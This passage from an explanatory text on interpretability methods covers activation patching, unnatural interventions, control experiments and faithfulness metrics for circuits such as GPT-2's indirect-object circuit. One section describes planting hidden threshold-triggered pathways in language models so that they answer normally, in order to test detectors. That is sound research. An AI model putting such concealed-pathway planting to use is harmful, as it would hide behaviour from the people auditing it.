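Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so an experimenter can replace H's contribution to M's input and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose that, along one direction in the stream, H writes 2 on the France prompt and −1 on the Italy prompt, and M's total input on the France prompt is 5. The experimenter gives M the input 5 − 2 + (−1) = 2. All other components still receive H's original output, and those between H and M keep their original activations so that the change can't reach M by another route. M's new output then enters the stream, and later layers compute as usual.

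Suppose overwriting H everywhere lowers the Paris–Rome difference by 2.0, and changing only M's input lowers it by 1.6. Then most of the effect can pass directly from H to M. But the effects of separate paths may not add up to 2.0, because later layers may respond differently to several changes at once.

### Activations the model never produces

When overwriting an activation changes the output, the overwrite caused the change, but the new activation may have acted through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore overstates what patching shows when it credits the method with "definitive causal claims".

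*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose all natural activations of one class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. An intervention that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin.

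They also built a small circuit in which such an activation gives the expected answer by the wrong route. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input exceeds a threshold. Their outputs add up to a score, and any score above zero means class A. To turn a B into an A, the intervention, called mean-difference patching, adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

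| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, as intended. In the first, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural A and B. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would wrongly count the patch as evidence about how the network recognises A.

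One remedy they suggest is to move the patched activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. In the first case, this silences unit 3, and the answer no longer changes. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A's, and the circuit gives it a score of 0. So an activation between natural ones may not behave like them, which is also a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

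Grant and colleagues measured divergence in real models for three common methods, including mean-difference patching, and found that each moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural variation did. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. Whether a divergence matters depends on how it affects later layers and on what the experimenter wants to claim. For example, in the two-number stream whose second number no component reads, an experimenter could set that number to a million without affecting anything later.

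Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether anyone can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold above the highest value that any of their test prompts produced, so the models answered those prompts exactly as before. They then intervened on activations. Whenever an intervention gave the expected answer, they switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

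Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model chooses between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change in the activation switch the model's choice.

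This casts doubt on automatic filters based on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, exceeds 2, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, a version of this distance had AUROCs ranging from 0.28 to 0.82. The threshold of 2 is also questionable, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions. A typical activation with 768 dimensions therefore has a distance of about 28, so without some rescaling the filter would flag almost everything.

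Liu and Chen's own detector measures effects downstream of the intervention. They rerun the model while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. If the difference falls from 4.0 to 1.0 and a typical natural difference is 3.0, the hidden-pathway contribution is (4.0 − 1.0) / 3.0 = 1. The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual units outside their natural ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that compares combinations of neurons did better on most of these, but was still at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

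In the same models without planted pathways, no successful patch of a full activation had a contribution above 1, and at most 0.8 per cent of successes from the other standard interventions did. This is reassuring only about pathways that the detector can detect. With planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that drove units out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that didn't.

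Interventions found by optimisation should be treated with more suspicion than activations copied from one prompt to another. When Liu and Chen optimised a direction to change the pronoun, between 81 and 100 per cent of the successes ran mainly through detectable planted pathways. They tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers only in GPT-2, where it cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent but lowered the success rate from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. Grant and colleagues used a related penalty that keeps the patched activation itself close to natural ones. In a synthetic task, it reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, though they warn that lower divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

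Replacement values for a single component should come from real prompts that differ as little as possible from the original, and testers should then check whether later neurons leave their usual ranges. Grant and colleagues also advise repeating the patch in several contexts, because an unnatural activation that has no effect in one context can change the answer in another.

### Ruling out broad or accidental effects

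A natural replacement value still doesn't make the result specific. Suppose ablating head H lowers the Paris–Rome difference by 2.4. The head might carry country names, or it might do something so general that removing it harms every answer. Five controls help to separate these possibilities:

| Control | Example for head H | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random components of equal size | Ablate other single heads in the same layer | Many of them also lower the difference by about 2.4 |
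| Matched negative inputs | "Anatole France was born in", where France is a surname | The ablation changes this answer just as much |
| Reworded prompts | "France is governed from the city of" | The effect disappears |
| Other behaviours | Arithmetic and subject–verb agreement | These suffer as much as the capitals do |
| Cheap baselines | Delete the direction of the token "France" instead | This works as well, with no more damage elsewhere |

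*When Circuits Are Too Broad* combines the last four into a protocol called "mechanistic unit tests". It treats an effect on the target behaviour as necessary but far from sufficient evidence for a claim. A proposed mechanism must also survive irrelevant rewording, fail on matched negatives, avoid damage elsewhere and beat simple baselines with the same budget.

The protocol summarises the trade-off in a "specificity frontier", a plot of the effect on the target against damage to other behaviours as the intervention gets stronger. Suppose ablating H lowers the target metric by 2.4 and other metrics by 1.1, while a simple baseline lowers them by 1.5 and 0.2. Their specificity is hard to compare at full strength because their effects on the target differ. The experimenter can match the effects by moving H's output only part of the way to its mean, so that the target also falls by 1.5. If other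 metrics still fall by 0.5, the baseline is the more specific intervention.

A controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, showed that evidence from the target alone can hide failures involving wording and negation. For example, an intervention might respond to the word "good" and treat "not good" the same way. Because the pilot tested only one small model, it can't show how common such failures are among published circuits.

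The random control has to repeat every step of the original search. When an investigator patches 1,024 heads and reports the best one, chance will make some effects look large. If no head matters and the measured effects vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest will usually be around 0.3. Comparing it with one random head would make it look three times larger than noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) avoids this error. Its control puts random vectors into each head, ranks the heads by how well these work, and then patches the top-ranked heads together, as the real experiment does with real activations.

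No single control catches every defect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares three cases, each with a defect that a different control exposed. Random components of matched importance, for instance, can't show whether a patch worked because of some irrelevant property of the prompt that supplied the activation. The investigators fixed each control before seeing the data it would apply to, so they couldn't choose one because the result passed it. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard set of controls, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the field needs one.

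### A test on a production model

Most of these experiments use small open models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of intervention to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model made by Anthropic, to support the system-level claim that it has a small set of internal representations that many later processes can read, and that it uses them for reasoning it doesn't write out. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes information consciously accessible by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

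Gurnee and colleagues find the representations by computing how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaging this over 1,000 prompts. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, that direction makes the model more likely to output the token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The "J-space" component of an activation is the part that can be made up from a few of them.

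The basic intervention swaps two directions. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, while leaving the rest unchanged, changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

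The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer, "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer.

These swaps show that the directions affect reasoning, but other directions might affect it just as much. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder.

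The remainder might have worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an ordinary run, and success fell from 28 to 6 per cent. This is the strongest experiment in the study because it tests a route through the model, much as path patching does, and the result could easily have been the opposite.

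Another experiment tested whether different processes read the same representation. The experimenters made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. The answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The result supports the idea that processes share a representation for some concepts, but a success rate of about 40 per cent at normal strength is well short of showing that the model always works this way.

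The claim also predicts which tasks the interventions should not affect. In eight short passages, swapping the model's internal representation of the passage's language, for example from Spanish to French, changed its answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When it had to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both kinds of task, so the information was present throughout but the model used it only for some behaviours.

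Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten most active directions at every position over a range of layers. They spared tokens that the model was about to output, so as not to block the answer itself. When they ablated the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. They also removed random directions for comparison. Ten random directions usually hold less of an activation than ten chosen for being strongly active, so this control is weak unless the experimenter matches the size of the change. In a separate test of how the model describes experiences, they did use controls of matching size, which had little effect.

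A last set of ablations targeted the attention heads that seemed, from their weights, to copy J-space content between positions. The experimenters zeroed the top 1 per cent of these heads and, for comparison, an equal number of random heads from the same layers. Zeroing the targeted heads cut the model's success rate at reporting a concept injected into its activations from 0.54 to 0.09, while zeroing the random heads caused no drop. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction changed at 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads. The effect was therefore much larger on the claimed function than on general prediction. Repeating the test with resampled values would be useful, because zeroing a head also removes any constant that later layers depend on.

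*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers some support from outside the study. In three open models, it removed the direction of a concept that the question depended on. The models kept their original answers 72, 71 and 61 per cent of the time, while removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. One of the models passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Removing the direction in only its second pass had no effect because later passes rebuilt it.

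The interventions make it likely that Sonnet 4.5 relies on these directions for many tasks that involve unspoken intermediate steps, but they don't yet give a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues can't say what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or predict which new tasks will depend on it. The lens finds only concepts with a single-token name. It lists active concepts without showing how the model relates them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together whatever the model is doing with them. The controls with random directions and random heads make general damage an unlikely explanation for the results. They are less useful for ruling out hidden pathways of the kind that Liu and Chen planted, because a random change may not activate a pathway that a targeted swap does.

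## Testing whether a set of components accounts for a behaviour

Patching and ablation find components that matter one at a time, but a list of such components may still leave out something the model needs. Suppose an investigator claims that six heads, two MLP layers and the connections between them form the circuit behind the Paris–Rome difference. Three tests treat that circuit as a unit:

1. For faithfulness, keep the circuit and ablate everything else. The model should answer almost as before.
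2. For completeness, ablate the circuit and keep everything else. The behaviour should disappear.
3. For minimality, ablate the circuit's parts one by one, with everything outside the circuit already ablated. Each removal should change the answer.

Let m be the behaviour metric averaged over a set of prompts, and let "empty" stand for the model with every component ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score a circuit with a widely used formula:

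faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

A matching number for completeness is the share of the behaviour that survives when the circuit is gone:

share remaining = (m(model without circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a remaining share of 0. Suppose the investigator ablates by copying activations from the Italy prompt. The empty model then answers as the full model does on the Italy prompt, with a Paris–Rome difference of −1.0. On the France prompt, the full model has a difference of 3.0. If the circuit alone reaches 2.6, its faithfulness is (2.6 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit still reaches 0.2, the remaining share is (0.2 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.3. The two numbers add up to more than 1, so the rest of the model can also do some of what the circuit does.

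Leaving out the empty-model term can hide this, because the second ratio would then be 0.2 / 3.0 = 0.07, and the circuit would seem to contain nearly everything. For minimality, suppose removing one head lowers the circuit's value from 2.6 to 1.8, and removing another instead lowers it to 2.58. The first head accounts for 20 per cent of the gap between the model and the empty model, and the second for 0.5 per cent. The investigator needs a cutoff to decide whether the second head belongs in the circuit.

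Faithfulness scores can exceed 1, so they are not percentages, although researchers often write them that way. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in Gemma. A score far above 1 is not a sign of a good circuit, because it means either that the ablated components normally suppress the answer or that the replacement values distort what the circuit computes.

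### The indirect object identification circuit

The circuit that researchers have tested most often comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

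A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads in seven classes carry out this procedure.

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
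| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and supply the same information |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Last token | Read that information and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last token | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

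Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. The name movers had the largest direct positive effect on the logit difference. A test of these heads in isolation supported the label. When name tokens were passed through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Path patching then identified four heads that affect what the name movers attend to. Changing that connection made the name movers attend more to "John", so the researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads.

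To test what information the earlier heads pass on, Wang and colleagues next patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences that signalled a different position for the first "John". The resulting fall in logit difference was at least 88 per cent as large as the fall from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large. These heads therefore pass on mainly the repeated name's position rather than its identity.

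This result also shows how a modular test can mislead. Researchers already knew that induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The induction heads in this circuit do that on repeated sequences of random tokens. In the name task, however, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position. A description based on the random sequences would capture a real ability of the induction heads but misstate what they contribute to the name task.

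To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They computed a separate average for each template, so the averages keep the sentence's grammar but contain no information about a repeated name. Averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, and detecting this is part of the circuit's task.

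The circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent of that value. The percentage comes from the faithfulness formula, with the empty score taken as zero.

Their test of completeness is stricter than removing the circuit once. Suppose either of two identical circuits can produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only that one leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, this gap should be small:

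incompleteness = |m(circuit without K) − m(model without K)|

If K is the whole circuit, the gap is the difference between the empty model and the model without the circuit, which is the numerator of the remaining share, apart from its sign. Testing smaller subsets can reveal more specific omissions, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's full logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

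A part may seem useless while another can do its job, so the minimality test looked for a set K of other parts to remove first, chosen for each part so that its own removal would then matter. Removing each part then changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's 3.56, which is a low threshold.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so an investigator who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred it. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found equally large gaps between each circuit and the full model.

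The circuit also explains only part of the model's computation, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place. Ablating all MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore shows which 26 heads matter when the MLP layers are intact, but not what those layers contribute.

The most persuasive test changed the input instead of ablating components. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have found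 such examples without knowing the circuit.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested this same circuit in different ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original score came from ablating nodes, which are whole components, but the circuit's description also lists edges, the connections between components. Ablating every edge outside the circuit, including unlisted connections between two heads in the circuit, gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. When the ablation also followed the token positions in the circuit's description, the median score was well over 100 per cent, even though this version matches the original hypothesis best.

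Replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages over many such sentences, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores were also consistently lower when the test left each listed head intact at every token position than when it ablated the head at positions outside the circuit's description. Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the score, as did using prompts that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went…") rather than second.

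A circuit's score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives (3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 89 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real data.

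The scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. Like the normalised effect of a patch, this ratio is unreliable when its denominator is close to zero, so the extreme scores are partly due to the formula. But even the scores for the middle half of the prompts varied widely. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. A mechanism that the model really uses should also match it on individual prompts.

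There may be no single correct ablation, because each one defines a different task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its mechanism is known exactly. For each character, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical value, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

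Earlier researchers had compared the results of three automatic circuit-finding methods with the correct circuit under zero ablation, although all three methods used or approximated resampling. The methods therefore appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges, then compared the results of all three with the correct circuit under resampling, and all three matched it perfectly.

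The same distinction applies to the name circuit. If the components outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuit has to include everything that leads the model to predict a name at all. Replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

### Formal tests of six circuits

A faithfulness score of 87 per cent isn't enough to decide whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the three requirements into statistical tests. Each test's null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so rejecting it indicates a defect in the circuit being tested.

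| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | The two don't perform equally well |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are independent of the full model's | Relevant information remains outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a random extra edge does, over 90 per cent of the time | The edge is unnecessary |

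The minimality test needs examples of useless edges for comparison, but nobody knows in advance which edges are useless. Shi and colleagues made some by adding a random path to the circuit and removing one of that path's edges. Because they tested many edges, they divided the significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 100 edges, an edge would count as unnecessary only if its result were significant at the 0.0005 level.

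They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
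|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits with partial success came from toy transformers, and the two that failed every test came from GPT-2 small. The failures on minimality were substantial, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20 per cent of the name circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

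A pass means only that the test found no defect in the data, so more circuits would pass if the test used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real defects. The equivalence test also counts how often a circuit beats the model but ignores by how much. A circuit would pass if it beat the model by 3.0 on half of the prompts and lost by 3.0 on the other half, but would fail if it always won by 0.01.

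Two easier tests compare a circuit with random circuits. The name and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of edges from outside it. These circuits are therefore far better than chance, even though none is an exact account of the behaviour.

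How much damage removing a circuit causes is a poor guide to the circuit's quality on its own, though. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, replacing only the circuit hurt faithfulness more than replacing the entire model did on the name and greater-than tasks. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing everything is the same as running the model normally on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which can move the answer further from the original.

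### Choosing between two circuits

Automatic methods produce many candidate circuits, and investigators use faithfulness to choose among them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined how often this leads to the wrong choice. They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of four tasks in trained language models, including the name, greater-than and docstring tasks. Each circuit they found was the same size as the published circuit for its task.

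They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts using KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured behaviour by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, on the greater-than task, a valid later year. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with higher faithfulness does worse on behaviour. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three ablations in the faithfulness test, with behaviour always measured under resampling.

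| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero | Average loss when misranked (resample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |

With resampling, choosing the wrong circuit usually lowers agreement by only one or two percentage points, which would rarely change an investigator's conclusions, and many of these pairs were nearly tied. Zero ablation is much worse. When Geng and colleagues made candidates by swapping edges in the published greater-than circuit, ranking them by faithfulness under zero ablation got 53.4 per cent of pairs wrong, about the same as choosing at random, and the preferred circuit did 25.5 points worse on average.

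Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. With resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4 per cent of pairs from the discovery methods, and probability difference misranked 17.6 per cent.

Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they chose 100 clear misrankings from these tasks and from InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known circuits. They restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside both circuits. In 96 cases, some restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was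 enough.

The search allowed up to 50 random attempts per case, so the success rate is less striking than it looks. Geng and colleagues offer restoration only as a diagnosis, not as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain the information that the circuit is supposed to compute.

The study's measure of behaviour has the same weakness as the score it is used to judge, because it also runs the circuit among resampled activations. The study shows that two reasonable measures often disagree about which circuit is better, but neither establishes which circuit the model relies on, because different mechanisms can give the same answers. The published docstring circuit agreed with the full model on only 34 per cent of test prompts, while the name circuit agreed on 99 per cent.

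### Variants of the same task

A circuit found on one set of prompts may describe only those prompts. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. The name task, for example, had versions with two and three people. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5 per cent of the model's edges, and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

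Across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For the name task in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs had circuits that transferred both ways. Some of the losses in faithfulness were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

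The seven pairs for which transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. The 86 pairs for which it failed in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. A transfer also counts as failed even if the shortfall is small, as long as it is larger than the noise.

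High faithfulness across a varied set of prompts doesn't rule out several mechanisms either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Only 28 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges were in both the addition circuit and the box circuit, although its scores make it look like a mechanism that serves both tasks. Another 55 per cent were only in the box circuit, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, and 2 per cent were in neither. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, to be tested by transfer.

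### Circuits in which no single part matters much

The name circuit has a few heads with large effects, which makes it easy to test part by part. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a different kind of circuit in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads find the labels that followed similar sentences and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label.

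Removing 20 readers together lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.74, which roughly halves the odds of a right answer. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect (+0.02). Removing any single reader alone lowered the relative log-probability by at most 0.09, so an investigator who tested heads one at a time and kept only those with an effect of at least 0.1 would discard every reader.

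Removing a set K first, as Wang and colleagues did, reveals a head whose work another head can take over. This helps less when the answer is a sum of many small contributions, because each one stays small whichever others are removed. Such heads have to be removed in groups, and the effect compared with that of removing random groups of the same size. The groups should be separated by function. Removing 24 of the brakes nearly tripled the model's margin for the right label, so removing readers and brakes together could hide the effect of both.

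Gao and Gao report that the heads they name reproduce the behaviour on their own. How to interpret this result depends on the values given to the other heads. They use mean ablation, which replaces each of those heads' outputs with its average over a set of prompts. If every prompt in the set ends where a label is due, the averages may already lead the model to produce a label, so that the named heads only have to choose which one, much as the name circuit only had to choose between the names.

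### What to report with a faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two of them used the same ablation method, so their scores are not directly comparable. The original 87 per cent for the name circuit depended on at least these choices:

| Choice | In the original test of the name circuit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names | Match between full output probabilities |
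| Prompts | 15 templates, with the names in either order | One template or one order |
| Components open to ablation | Attention heads, with all MLP layers intact | Heads and MLP layers |
| Unit of ablation | Nodes | Edges |
| Token positions | Those in the circuit's description | All positions |
| Replacement value | Average over three-name sentences, by template | Zero, or one other prompt's activations |
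| Direction | Ablate the rest during a run on the original prompt | Copy the circuit's activations into a run on a corrupted prompt |
| Empty score | Taken as zero | Measured |
| Averaging | Average the differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average |

Some of these choices follow from the claim. If the circuit is a set of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges and treat positions separately. The direction of patching depends on what the investigator wants to rule out. Copying the circuit's activations into a corrupted run lets information from the original prompt spread through connections outside the circuit, while ablating everything else confines that information to the circuit.

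Investigators should report a circuit's size alongside its faithfulness score, because a circuit containing the whole model is always perfectly faithful. They should also report the spread of scores across prompts, including the worst cases, because an average of 1 can come from scores of 0 and 2. They should decide what to report before computing any scores, just as they should set the pass mark of a modular test in advance.

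## Testing whether the model follows the claimed algorithm

Even a perfectly faithful circuit shows only which components can produce a behaviour, not what they compute. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and an investigator has found the components it needs to do so. They might add a and b first and then add c, or they might start with b + c. Both procedures always give the right total, so the answers alone can't show which one the network follows. The procedures differ in their intermediate variables, the values they produce on the way to the answer.

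To test a claimed algorithm, the investigator has to say which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's intermediate variables. Changing that part should then change the model's answer to the exact value that the algorithm gives when the matching variable changes in the same way.

### Interchange interventions

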